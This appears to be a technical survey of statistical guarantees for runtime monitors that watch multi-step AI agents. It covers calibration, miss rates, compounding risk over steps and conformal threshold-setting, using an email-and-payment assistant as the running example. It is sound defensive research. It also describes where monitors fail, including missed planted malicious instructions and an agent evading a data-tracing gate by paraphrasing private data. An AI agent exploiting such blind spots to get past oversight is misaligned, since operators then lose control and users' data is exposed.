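# Statistical runtime guarantees for monitoring multi-step AI agents

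## Runtime monitors, agent runs and the kinds of guarantee

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a sequence of actions. It might search a database, edit a file and then send a message, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. A runtime monitor examines these actions as they happen and can raise an alarm, block an action or stop the agent. A statistical runtime guarantee is a proved upper limit on how often a monitor makes a particular kind of mistake, under stated assumptions about the agent and the data. Run length matters now because agents already work for hundreds of steps with little or no human supervision, as *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) notes. The models behind these agents are also changing fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026),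 written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the capabilities of public models relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

A run, or trajectory, is the full record of an agent's work on one task: the request, each action and the observation it returns, and the final result. A step is one action together with its observation, and H is the number of steps in a run. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, write a run as the sequence o₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on, where o₀ is the user's request, a₁ the first action and o₁ what the environment returned. Chen and colleagues add the agent's written reasoning before each action. They also distinguish the complete run, which determines whether intervention was needed, from the part available to a monitor when it decides, which at step 12 is only the first 12 steps.

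The simplest monitors are turn limits and keyword filters. More capable ones rely on a judge, a fallible model that takes in the run so far and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. The judge may be another language model or a small classifier attached to the agent's internal activations. The monitor acts when the score reaches a threshold, λ. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar monitor in a commercial coding agent, with a classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. The classifier checks the riskier actions before they execute. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to a human.

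The example used from here on is an office assistant that sends email and makes payments in runs of up to 40 steps, adapted from one in Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*. It has three rules:

- never exceed a daily payment cap per recipient;
- send nothing after the user has revoked access;
- never email private data outside the company.

An ordinary program can check the payment cap and the revocation rule exactly if it has a reliable clock and a record of past actions. The email rule depends on what counts as private data, which only a judge can assess. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector of personal information as an example of a check that can fail on any call.

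The assistant's operator wants at most 5% of runs to contain a missed violation. The run-level risk is the probability that a run contains at least one violation the monitor missed. Nobody can measure this risk directly on a live system, because counting misses requires the true labels. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) makes this point about a closely related run-level error. The operator instead uses calibration runs, which are n recorded runs that people have labelled.

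### Why a risk score is not an error rate

Raw scores from language models are often unreliable as probabilities, so a score of 0.05 may not mean a 5% chance of a violation. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) found an average gap of 0.22 to 0.27 between a judge's stated confidence and its accuracy. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) examined 367 decisions by a judge of agents' tool calls and found that its high-confidence flags almost never fell on real attacks. The sample held only one attack, which the judge missed, so the result is informative about false alarms but provides very little evidence about misses.

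Rescaling can repair much of this. A judge is calibrated if, among all runs it scores p, a fraction p contain a violation. But a calibrated score can still be worthless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) gives the example of a constant score equal to the overall frequency of violations. If 10% of runs contain violations, a judge that gives every run 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell runs apart.

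Even an informative, calibrated judge does not supply an error rate. A judge is calibrated if each score matches the fraction of runs with that score that contain violations, whereas the miss rate is the fraction of violating runs that score below the threshold. Suppose the office assistant's judge is perfectly calibrated and gives each of 1,000 runs one of four scores: 500 runs get 0.01, 300 get 0.05, 100 get 0.2 and 100 get 0.6. These groups then contain 5, 15, 20 and 60 violating runs, or 100 in total. A monitor that acts only at 0.6 catches 60 of them and misses 40. This 40% miss rate is not one of the scores. It depends on how the judge distributes violating runs across the scores, which the operator can learn only from labelled runs.

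Good ranking does not guarantee good detection either. Researchers often summarise a judge by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable case. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a classifier on the activations of an agent facing planted malicious instructions and measured an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, the same classifier caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The results differ partly because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts and the alarm rates over cases of ten attempts each. The test set was also slightly smaller than Gao's own minimum of 40 unsafe cases. Even with these caveats, the zero detection rate is strong evidence against treating the AUROC of 0.92 as a measure of protection.

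### Misses, false alarms and their denominators

A miss is a violation that the monitor lets through. A false alarm is an intervention against acceptable behaviour. The table compares five threshold settings on the same 1,000 runs. Of these runs, 100 contain one violation each and 900 are acceptable.

| Monitor acts when the score is | Violating runs missed (of 100) | Missed runs as a share of all 1,000 | Acceptable runs interrupted (of 900) |
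|---|---|---|---|
| any value | 0 (0%) | 0% | 900 (100%) |
| 0.05 or more | 5 (5%) | 0.5% | 405 (45%) |
| 0.2 or more | 20 (20%) | 2% | 120 (13%) |
| 0.6 or more | 40 (40%) | 4% | 40 (4.4%) |
| never | 100 (100%) | 10% | 0 (0%) |

A monitor that never acts can meet a requirement that only limits false alarms to below 5%, as Sadhuka and colleagues point out. If the only requirement is to miss at most 5% of violations, the monitor can block everything. This happened when Ray set thresholds for 23 judges on 132 short task instructions. At a 5% miss target, all 23 blocked everything. At a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of the violations and wrongly blocked 78% of the acceptable items. The instructions lacked the context of a real run, so these figures probably understate what a well-informed judge can do.

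The same trade-off appears in Anthropic's coding monitor, which runs a fast filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The false-alarm rate was measured on 10,000 tool calls, but the miss rate was measured on only 52 actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

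Missed violations can be measured as a share of all runs or as a share of violating runs. The office assistant's operator set a limit on the share of all runs that contain a missed violation. Acting at 0.6 meets that limit, at 4%, although the monitor misses 40% of violating runs. The run-level risk is the share of runs that violate times the share of violating runs that the monitor misses, here 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. If only 4% of runs contained violations, the operator could switch the monitor off and still meet the limit. If 20% of runs contained violations and the judge still missed 40% of them, the risk would be 8%, which exceeds the limit.

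A published error rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Anthropic's 17% is the share of dangerous actions that its pipeline missed. Its report doesn't give the frequency of such actions in ordinary use, so readers can't calculate what share of sessions contains a miss. The rate also depends on the cases tested. The same pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a later version missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with paid testers, and 7% of a set of attacks built to defeat it. The company warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

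### Exchangeable runs

To apply a rate from recorded calibration runs to a future run, the operator needs an assumption that connects them. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the joint probability distribution of the calibration runs and the new run does not depend on their order. Under exchangeability, if the runs are sorted by score and there are no ties, the new run is equally likely to land in any position.

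Suppose the operator collects 501 requests from an ordinary month, shuffles them, and has the same version of the assistant carry out each one from a fresh start. If the first 500 runs are used for calibration and the last is the new run, the runs are exchangeable. They need not be independent; they may all share one price list with the same error. Now suppose the operator calibrates in May, and in June the company connects the assistant to a mailbox full of customer records. The assistant then has more chances to leak private data in a June run than it had in any May run. Swapping a June run with a May run would change the distribution, so the argument about positions no longer applies.

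Steps within one run are generally not exchangeable because each depends on the ones before it. Lin and colleagues list this among the limits of conformal methods for agents. Many methods avoid the problem by treating a whole run as a single data point.

Chen and colleagues use a version of the assumption that applies separately to runs that need intervention and runs that do not. It rules out systematic change within either class but allows the mix of the two to change. A bound on the share of violating runs missed therefore still holds if violations become more frequent, provided the new violations resemble the old ones, whereas a bound on missed violations as a share of all runs does not. This approach needs more data because only violating runs count towards the miss rate. If one run in ten contains a violation, 500 calibration runs supply only about 50 that count.

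### Four kinds of guarantee

Suppose many companies have identical assistants, and each records its own 500 calibration runs and sets its own threshold. A guarantee on average over calibration draws limits the mean risk across these companies to, say, 5%, but half of them could be running at 2% and the other half at 8%. Conformal risk control, which chooses a threshold from recorded runs and is explained in a later section, gives guarantees of this kind. Ray's certificate for the miss risk of a blocking monitor is one of them. The great advantage of such a guarantee is that it requires only exchangeability. However, it doesn't establish whether a particular company's threshold is one of the bad ones, which is likely to be what that company cares about most.

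A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee addresses that question. It sets a limit α on the error rate and allows a small probability δ that the calibration data were misleading. With α and δ both at 5%, at least 95% of the companies would have a true error rate of 5% or less, and the rest would have no guaranteed limit. Sadhuka and colleagues prove such a bound for false alarms and note that it implies an average guarantee at the level α + δ. With too few calibration runs, their procedure returns a threshold at which the monitor never raises an alarm, so the bound holds but the monitor is useless.

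This kind of bound also needs a stronger assumption. Gao observes that exchangeability without independence does not suffice. For example, 500 identical copies of one run are exchangeable, but they contain only as much information as one run. Chen and colleagues obtain PAC-type bounds on both false alarms and misses without independence, but they also require that the learned monitor barely changes when one training run is left out. It also matters which cases a bound covers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a PAC bound on a judge's wrong verdicts that covers only the cases where the judge returns a verdict, and the others go to a human reviewer.

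Both kinds of guarantee can be stated for a single check, but a monitor may check the office assistant 40 times in a run, and each check could raise a false alarm. A guarantee that is valid at every check limits the probability that any false alarm occurs during the run. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) makes this the primary requirement of a monitor. One tool for this is the e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays small with high probability as long as nothing is wrong. A guarantee can combine this validity with the other properties, as in Sadhuka and colleagues' bound, which is both PAC and valid at every step. On its own, validity at every step does not limit how many violations go undetected or how many steps pass before an alarm.

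The remaining kind of guarantee involves no error probability. A shield, a component that checks each proposed action against a formal rule, can keep a running total for each recipient and refuse any payment that would exceed the cap. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the same idea to sequences of tool calls, blocking at the first action that permanently breaks a rule. The guarantee covers only the rule as written and depends on the facts given to the shield. If the clock is wrong, or the assistant can pay through a channel that bypasses the shield, payments can exceed the cap even though the proof is valid. The shield also allows a payment to a fraudster that stays under the cap, because it breaks no rule. Some requirements are hard to express in this form. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that the simplest temporal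 logic cannot express a limit on an error rate over a moving window because it has no arithmetic. The office assistant's operator can get this kind of guarantee for the payment cap and for revoked access. The rule about private data depends on a judge, so the operator can at best bound how often the judge lets a violation through.

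## How risk adds up over many steps

The office assistant's 5% limit on missed violations applies to whole runs, but a judge that scores one step at a time has 40 chances to miss something in a 40-step run. The share of runs that fail depends on the error rate at each step and on whether the errors fall in the same runs or in different ones.

### The union bound and the product formula

Let Eₖ be the event that step k contains a violation and the monitor misses it, and let pₖ be the share of all runs in which that happens. A run fails if at least one of E₁ to E_H occurs, and the run-level risk is the share of runs that fail. The sum p₁ + p₂ + … + p_H counts each failed run once for every miss, so it is at least as large as the run-level risk. If each pₖ is at most α, the run-level risk is at most Hα.

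The union bound says that the chance of at least one error across all steps is at most the sum of the error chances at each step, however the steps depend on each other. An operator can therefore set a total error budget and divide it equally among the steps, which is called a Bonferroni correction. A 5% budget over 40 steps allows 0.125% per step.

If a monitor misses each violating step independently with probability α, its run-level risk is the probability of missing at least one of H violating steps, which is 1 − (1 − α)^H. With α = 1% and 100 violating steps, the monitor catches every violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it misses at least one in 63% of such runs. The risk depends on the number of violating steps rather than the length of the run, so if only two of the 100 steps were violations, the same monitor would miss at least one in about 2% of runs.

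*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, by Zhenpeng Li, proves that the product formula is an upper bound even without independence if, among runs with no miss so far, the chance of a miss at the next step is at most α. The probability of a clean run is the product of these conditional success rates, each of which is at least 1 − α. An ordinary step guarantee doesn't imply this condition, because it averages over all runs. Suppose a monitor has a 5% miss rate at each of two steps, but never misses at both in the same run. The run-level risk is 10%, which exceeds the 9.75% from the product formula. Among the runs with no miss at the first step, 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, have a miss at the second, which is above the 5% limit.

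The table gives the union bound, capped at 100%, followed by the product formula.

| Miss probability per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% / 1.0% | 4% / 3.9% | 10% / 9.5% |
| 1% | 10% / 9.6% | 40% / 33% | 100% / 63% |
| 5% | 50% / 40% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 99% |

At risk levels an operator would accept, the two formulas barely differ. For a 5% risk budget over 40 steps, the product formula allows 0.128% per step instead of 0.125%. This gain is hardly worth the effort of establishing the stricter condition that the product formula requires.

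The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary failure to the calibration data, so with n runs it can't certify a rate below 1/(n + 1), as Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) note in *G-CARB*. With 500 runs, the lowest rate it can certify is about 0.2% per step, which adds up to 8% over 40 steps. To keep that total to 5%, the operator would have to certify 0.125% at every step, which takes at least 799 runs with no misses, whereas a 5% limit on whole runs needs only 19. The 500 runs may contain 20,000 steps, but steps from the same run are not exchangeable, so the operator can't treat them as 20,000 separate cases.

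### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Multiplying the confidence scores from each step can give the wrong chance that all the steps succeed, even when each score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the real chance that both steps succeed is 50%. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the real chance is zero.

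They also measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks. An agent built on the model Qwen3.5-9B attempted 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A step counted as wrong if it lengthened the plan that a built-in expert program would need to finish the task. Multiplying the step success rates gave a prediction that 49.0% of runs would have no wrong steps after 20 steps, but the actual share was 62.2%. After 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual share was 27.4%.

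The errors clustered in some runs while other runs had none, partly because some games were harder than others. When the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same game, the correlation between errors was about half as strong. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, they couldn't distinguish the correlation from zero under this definition of a wrong step, but two stricter definitions gave clearly positive correlations for both models.

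A weak correlation can still matter a great deal in a long run. Let sₖ be the success rate at step k over all runs, qₖ the success rate among runs with no earlier error, and Rₖ₋₁ the share of runs with no earlier error. If ρₖ is the correlation between a clean start and success at step k, then

qₖ − sₖ = ρₖ · √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

Suppose half of all runs are still clean, the step succeeds 98% of the time, and the correlation is 0.08, close to the 0.079 that the researchers measured across all games. The formula gives a success rate of 99.1% among clean runs, so their error rate is 0.9%, less than half the overall 2%.

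Multiplying the conditional rates qₖ gives the exact success rate of whole runs, even if the steps are dependent. But only runs that are still clean at step k provide data about qₖ. If 27% of 500 runs are still clean at some late step, the estimate for that step uses about 135 runs.

Multiplying a model's stated confidences, instead of measured success rates, adds a second error. In a separate experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that multiplying stated confidences greatly overestimated success. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence at individual steps contributed about ten times as much to the gap between predicted and actual success as the correlation did.

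All these measurements cover agents' errors rather than monitors' misses, so an operator would have to check whether a judge's misses cluster in the same way. If they do, the union bound still holds but overstates the risk.

### Measuring the overlap between two stages

Li tested how much of this pessimism an operator can remove by measuring how often stages fail together. In the first of the test system's two stages, a language model sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack. In the second, it assigns each attack to one of four variants. Each stage returns a set of labels, with a threshold calibrated so that the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. A run fails if either set leaves out the true label, so by the union bound the run-level risk is at most 10%.

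The study covered six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two datasets, one of denial-of-service attacks and one of probing attacks on connected devices. On average, 7.3% of runs failed. One of the 12 combinations of model and dataset slightly exceeded the limit, with 10.6% of runs failing. The guarantee allows this because it holds only on average over calibration draws.

If two stages fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact risk that at least one fails is p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂, where q₁₂ is the share of runs in which both fail. On the denial-of-service data, the correlation between the two failures was close to zero for every model, ranging from −0.04 to 0.05. On the probing data, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.78. The overall average was 0.30. If each stage fails in 5% of runs and the correlation is 0.30, both fail in 1.7% of runs and the run-level risk is 8.3%, compared with 9.75%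 if the failures were independent.

An estimated correlation may be too high, so inserting it into the formula doesn't guarantee a limit on the risk. Li compares two certificates that allow for sampling error. A joint audit runs both stages on fresh labelled cases, counts the cases in which either stage failed, and computes an exact upper confidence limit for the rate of such failures. A modular certificate computes an upper limit for each stage's failure rate, adds the two, and subtracts a lower limit for the rate at which both stages fail. The results below are averages over the 12 combinations.

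| Method | Upper limit on run-level risk |
|---|---|
| Union bound | 10.0% |
| Joint audit, 397 or 109 cases | 12.4% |
| Joint audit, 3,500 or 1,376 cases | 8.6% |
| Modular certificate, same large audit | 9.9% |

The large joint audit improved on the union bound by 13.7% in relative terms, while the modular certificate improved on it by only 0.6%. The modular version does worse because it adds the safety margins of three separate estimates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both certificates because they are PAC-type bounds on the thresholds actually in use, while the 10% figure is an average over calibration draws.

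Measuring the overlap helped only when the audit was large enough. An operator needs about 3/q₁₂ cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure, and that number ranged from 102 to 2,966 across the 12 combinations. Even the large audit got below 10% for only one of the six models on the denial-of-service data, where the stages rarely failed together, though it did so for all six on the probing data.

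Li also looked for the cause of the correlation by using a different model for each stage. On the probing data this barely changed the correlation, which was 0.51 either way. Shuffling the cases between stages reduced it to nearly zero. The correlation probably arises because some cases are hard for every model. In a chain where any single failure spoils the run, correlated failures spoil fewer runs because they tend to occur together. But the correlation also makes a second judge less useful as a backup. In the example with two 5% failure rates, both judges would fail in 1.7% of cases instead of 0.25%, and choosing a different model for the second judge might not help. The evidence comes from one kind of task, so other judges could behave differently.

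#### Correlation created by the labels

An earlier version of the same experiment gave a much higher average correlation, 0.78, and an estimated improvement of 37% over the union bound. In that version, the second stage named an attack technique, and each traffic category corresponded to exactly one technique. The second label only renamed the first in all 20,958 cases that Li checked. The two stages failed together mainly because of how the researcher had defined the labels, rather than how the models behaved.

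A milder form of this can occur whenever one stage picks a coarse category and the next picks a finer label within it. If every fine label in the second set belongs to a category in the first set, then whenever the first set omits the true category, the second also omits the true fine label. The probability that both stages fail therefore equals the failure rate of the coarse stage. The reduction in risk is real for that pipeline, but it arises because the two stages address nearly the same question. After Li gave the second stage a separate question, the average correlation fell to 0.30 and the estimated improvement to 14%. An operator who finds strongly correlated stages should first check whether one label determines the other.

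### Three or more stages

With two stages, subtracting the overlap from the sum of the failure rates gives the exact risk. With more stages, subtracting every pairwise overlap can give a result that is much too low. Suppose each of three checks fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, or 5%. All three fail together in the same 30 runs, and each also fails alone in 20 others. Each pairwise overlap is then 3%. The failure rates add up to 15%, which counts the 30 shared runs three times. Subtracting all three overlaps removes those runs three times, so they are no longer counted, and the result is 6%. The true risk is 9%, which includes the 30 shared runs and the 60 in which only one check fails.

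Subtracting every overlap gives a lower bound on the risk, so it can't serve as a safety guarantee. The error grows with the number of stages. At the average correlation in Li's experiment and a total budget of 10%, the bound reaches zero at eight stages.

A valid upper bound subtracts fewer overlaps. Draw each stage as a point and connect the points with links so that every stage is reachable and there are no loops. Mathematicians call this a spanning tree, and with H stages it has H − 1 links. The bound is

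run-level risk ≤ (sum of all pₖ) − (sum of qᵢⱼ over the links of the tree).

In the example, the tree has two links, so the bound is 15% − 6% = 9%, which equals the true risk.

The stages can be ordered so that each one after the first is linked to an earlier stage, its parent. Each failed run is counted once, at the first stage in this order where it fails. A run counted at a later stage k did not fail at k's parent, so the share of runs counted at k is at most pₖ minus the overlap between k and its parent. Adding up these shares gives the bound. Any spanning tree gives a valid bound, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest one. Li proves that the operator can safely choose this tree after seeing the audit data, as long as the confidence limits hold for all stages and all pairs at once.

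Pairwise overlaps can't determine the exact risk for three or more stages, even with unlimited data. Li constructs two cases in which each of three stages fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. The run-level risk is 73% in one case and 96% in the other. The tree bound gives 96%, and no valid upper bound for three stages can be lower if it uses only these rates.

The tree bound is unlikely to help the office assistant, whose 40 steps form 780 pairs. With 500 audited runs and 95% confidence, the simplest formula in Li's paper subtracts a safety margin of about 10 percentage points from each measured overlap, far more than any overlap between rare failures. Exact binomial limits are tighter, but they still count the overlap as zero for any pair of steps that never failed together in the audit.

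### Calibrating the highest score in a run

An operator who has the scores from every step doesn't need to estimate overlaps. All the scores in a run are at or below a threshold exactly when the highest one is. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) uses this fact to reduce each calibration run to its highest score, then sets the threshold from those n values.

With 500 runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the 476th smallest of the runs' highest scores. If a new run is exchangeable with these, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 25/501, or just under 5%. This bound holds for any number of steps and any dependence between them.

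Applying this to acceptable runs limits the chance of any false alarm during a run. For misses, the score to keep from each run is the lowest among its violating steps, because the monitor catches every violation if and only if that score reaches λ. This is a form of whole-run calibration, which the next section covers.

The method requires the scores of all stages on the same calibration cases. It also works best if the scores have comparable scales, because otherwise one stage will usually have the highest score. An operator who combines components from different vendors may have only a pass-or-fail record from each. Li designed the modular certificate for that situation and recommends Kotte's method whenever the operator can recalibrate all the stages together.

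Kotte tested the method on a pipeline that finds names in text, links each name to a database entry and assigns it a type. The target was for all three stages to stay within their thresholds in 90% of sentences. With 1,000 calibration sentences, the method reached 96.4%, a Bonferroni correction 93.4%, and separate calibration of each stage 86.5%. In a simulated six-stage pipeline, the method stayed near the target, but separate calibration dropped to about 53%, the rate expected if six independent stages each stay within their thresholds 90% of the time.

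Kotte computed the scores from each model's own preferred answer rather than the correct one, so these percentages measure how often the models were confident enough, not how often they were right. A rate well above the target also isn't an advantage in itself. If no two scores tie, the theorem puts the rate between 90% and 90.1%, so a rate of 96.4% means the threshold was looser than necessary.

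With a target of 80%, the method reached only 76.6%, while the Bonferroni correction reached 88.7%. Kotte attributes the shortfall to using a single threshold, but this explanation is incomplete because the theorem guarantees at least 80% on average with a single threshold when the data are exchangeable. Another check in the paper suggests that the calibration and test sentences differed. For the first stage alone, a 95% target produced 90.6% on the real test set but 95.0% after Kotte pooled and reshuffled the calibration and test sets. The method's mathematics is sound, but this experiment is weak evidence about how well it works in practice.

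### Harm that no single step contains

The bounds above combine failures located at particular steps, but some harm cannot be traced to a single step. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. A judge that looks at one step at a time may find each action acceptable. If the data labellers also judge steps individually, every pₖ is zero and so is the union bound, even though the run leaks private data.

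An operator can label the harmful step correctly and still control the wrong quantity. Suppose the operator requires that at most 5% of an agent's steps cause harm. One leak in a 40-step run is a rate of 2.5%, so the agent can meet the limit even if every run contains a leak.

CARB, the basic method of Yu and colleagues, instead keeps a ledger of harm for the whole run. The operator defines harmful events in advance, such as private data reaching an outside address, and the ledger records any that occur across all the actions the agent has executed. A gate scores each proposed action and stops the run if the score is above a threshold. The loss is 1 if a harmful event happens before the stop and 0 otherwise. To choose the threshold, the researchers replay n recorded runs and find the most permissive setting at which

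(1 + number of runs with harm before the stop)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the runs are exchangeable, the expected share of new runs with recorded harm is at most α, however the steps within a run depend on each other.

The gate must also distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. A gate that gives the same scores to emails with and without private data will block both equally often. If harm occurs in 20% of runs and the limit is 5%, such a gate would have to block at least 75% of the harmless emails. G-CARB, an extension of the method, therefore selects the earlier records that connect a private source to the proposed action. It finds these connections through shared identifiers, declared inputs and exact copies of content.

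The researchers tested both ideas on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool output may contain malicious instructions. They replayed 984 runs from each of two agents with 14 billion parameters. In three of the four settings they report, harm occurred in as many runs with a gate calibrated on the harmful-step rate as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of runs). Gates calibrated on the ledger kept the average below the limit in every setting. This is good evidence for controlling harm per run, although the step-rate gate also used less of the history, so the comparison changed two things at once.

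The evidence for tracing connections is weaker. At limits of 5% and 10%, G-CARB passed about half as many records to the scorer as a gate that used the full history, and the agents finished more tasks, but a random selection of the same size did about as well. The scorer adds points for private or malicious content even when that content is unrelated to the proposed action, so dropping almost any records lowers the score and prevents some unnecessary stops. At strict limits, the gates stopped almost every run, especially with the newer of the two agents.

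Tracing did matter in two sets of artificial cases that the researchers built to test it. Every gate with a run-level target stopped all the leaks, but only G-CARB let harmless work continue in both sets. However, G-CARB depends on visible traces. When the researchers removed both the information about where data came from and the exact text of the outgoing message, leaks were as frequent as with no gate. An agent that paraphrases private data might evade the gate in the same way. The guarantee also covers only the harm that the ledger records, and nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors.

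### Stage risks that add exactly

For some systems, the union bound is exact. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive model if its confidence is too low. They want to limit how often one of the models accepts a wrong answer. Each question has at most one accepted answer, so no failure is counted twice. The stage risks therefore add up to exactly the total risk, provided that each is measured as a share of all questions and not of the answers accepted at that stage.

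The operator divides the total budget α into stage budgets αₖ, fixes all the confidence thresholds, and then tests each stage on separate data. Stage k passes if (mₖ + 1)/(nₖ + 1) is at most αₖ, where mₖ is the number of wrong answers it accepts among nₖ questions. The operator deploys the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise uses a fallback chosen in advance. Sun and colleagues prove that the expected risk of the whole procedure is at most α, even if the stages' confidence scores are correlated.

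Testing each stage against its own share of the risk budget shows which stages exceed their share, which a single test of the whole system does not. On a set of general-knowledge questions with a total budget of 30%, the first model used 1.95 times its share and the second 2.62 times, so the operator knows which thresholds to tighten. The drawback is that a cascade can fail because of one stage even when the total looks acceptable. On mathematics problems with a 25% budget, the three test statistics added up to 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the third stage reached 3.12% against its own budget of 3.07%.

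The performance results are less persuasive. The main comparison uses a risk limit of 45%, which is far too loose for most safety purposes. At that limit, the method had 1.3 to 2 percentage points less risk than a single system-wide test on three benchmarks, a difference of four to six questions out of 300. The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three. The method also defines fallback answers as zero risk, even when they are wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The cascade rarely used them in this experiment, but one that used them often could give many wrong answers and still meet its limit.

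A monitor's misses don't add exactly in this way, because one run can contain several. The office assistant's operator can fix this by counting each failed run only once, at its first missed violation. The rates of first misses then add up to the run-level risk, as in the proof of the tree bound. The operator could allow 3% for first misses in steps 1 to 20 and 2% for those in steps 21 to 40, and would see which half of the run exceeds its budget. With the same correction for sample size, a 2% budget needs at least 49 labelled runs, compared with 799 for a separate 0.125% budget at each step.

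## Setting an alarm threshold from recorded runs

Suppose the office assistant's operator has 500 labelled runs, a judge that scores every step, and a 5% limit on the share of runs with a missed violation. Conformal risk control turns these into a threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It builds on conformal prediction, a technique from the late 1990s for producing sets of possible answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control limits the expected value of any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious.

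### From labelled runs to a threshold

People first read the recorded runs and mark every step that breaks a rule. The judge then scores the steps exactly as it would in operation. For each run i and each possible threshold λ, the operator records a loss Lᵢ(λ), which is 1 if any violating step scored below λ and 0 otherwise. A higher λ makes the monitor act less often, so raising it can add misses but never remove them. The loss is therefore monotone, meaning it never falls as λ rises.

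CARB's loss, which counts harm before the gate stops the run, is monotone too, because a higher threshold can only delay the stop.

The operator deploys the largest λ for which

(1 + L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the monitor acts on everything.

With 500 runs and a 5% limit, the losses can add up to at most 24, because 25/501 is just under 5% and 26/501 is above it. The operator takes the lowest score among the violating steps of each violating run and sets the threshold to the 25th smallest of these scores. If fewer than 25 runs contain a violation, the inequality holds even for a monitor that never acts.

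The added 1 treats the next run as a miss, and it can change the threshold. In the earlier table of 1,000 runs, a monitor that acted at scores of 0.2 or more missed violations in exactly 2% of runs. The left side of the inequality is then 21/1,001, or 2.1%, which exceeds a 2% limit, so the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.05. This raises the share of acceptable runs interrupted from 13% to 45%. A judge with finer scores would allow thresholds in between.

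The operator must choose the judge before looking at the calibration runs. An operator who tries ten judges on the same 500 runs and keeps the best one has used those runs both to choose the judge and to set the threshold, so the guarantee no longer follows. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that combining several scores into one preserves the guarantee if the combining formula comes from separate data. But in Kotte's tests, the combined scores ranked outputs only slightly better and never made a guarantee possible where no single score had.

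One threshold for all steps is usually a reasonable choice. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical frameworks and finds this design simple and effective. A single threshold adds almost no computation and doesn't require calibration runs of every length. Its main weakness is that the monitor can only be as good as the score it uses.

The same procedure can limit false alarms if the operator calibrates it on acceptable runs. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) does this for a filter on generated text, treating each word fragment as a step. The filter intervenes if the estimated safety of any fragment falls below a threshold, so the text's score is that of its least safe fragment. For the office assistant, the miss limit sets the highest permissible λ and the false-alarm limit sets the lowest. If the lowest is above the highest, no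 threshold meets both limits, and the operator needs a better judge, more data or looser limits. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several scores checked in order, each with its own threshold and risk budget.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the deployed threshold λ̂ with the threshold λ* that the operator could choose if the new run's loss were already known. Let λ* be the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 runs, including the new one, is at most α. The operator doesn't know the new run's loss, so they replace it with 1, its highest possible value. Any threshold that keeps the average at or below α with this replacement also does so with the true loss, so λ̂ is at most λ*. Since the loss never decreases as the threshold rises, the new run's loss at λ̂ is no greater than its loss at λ*.

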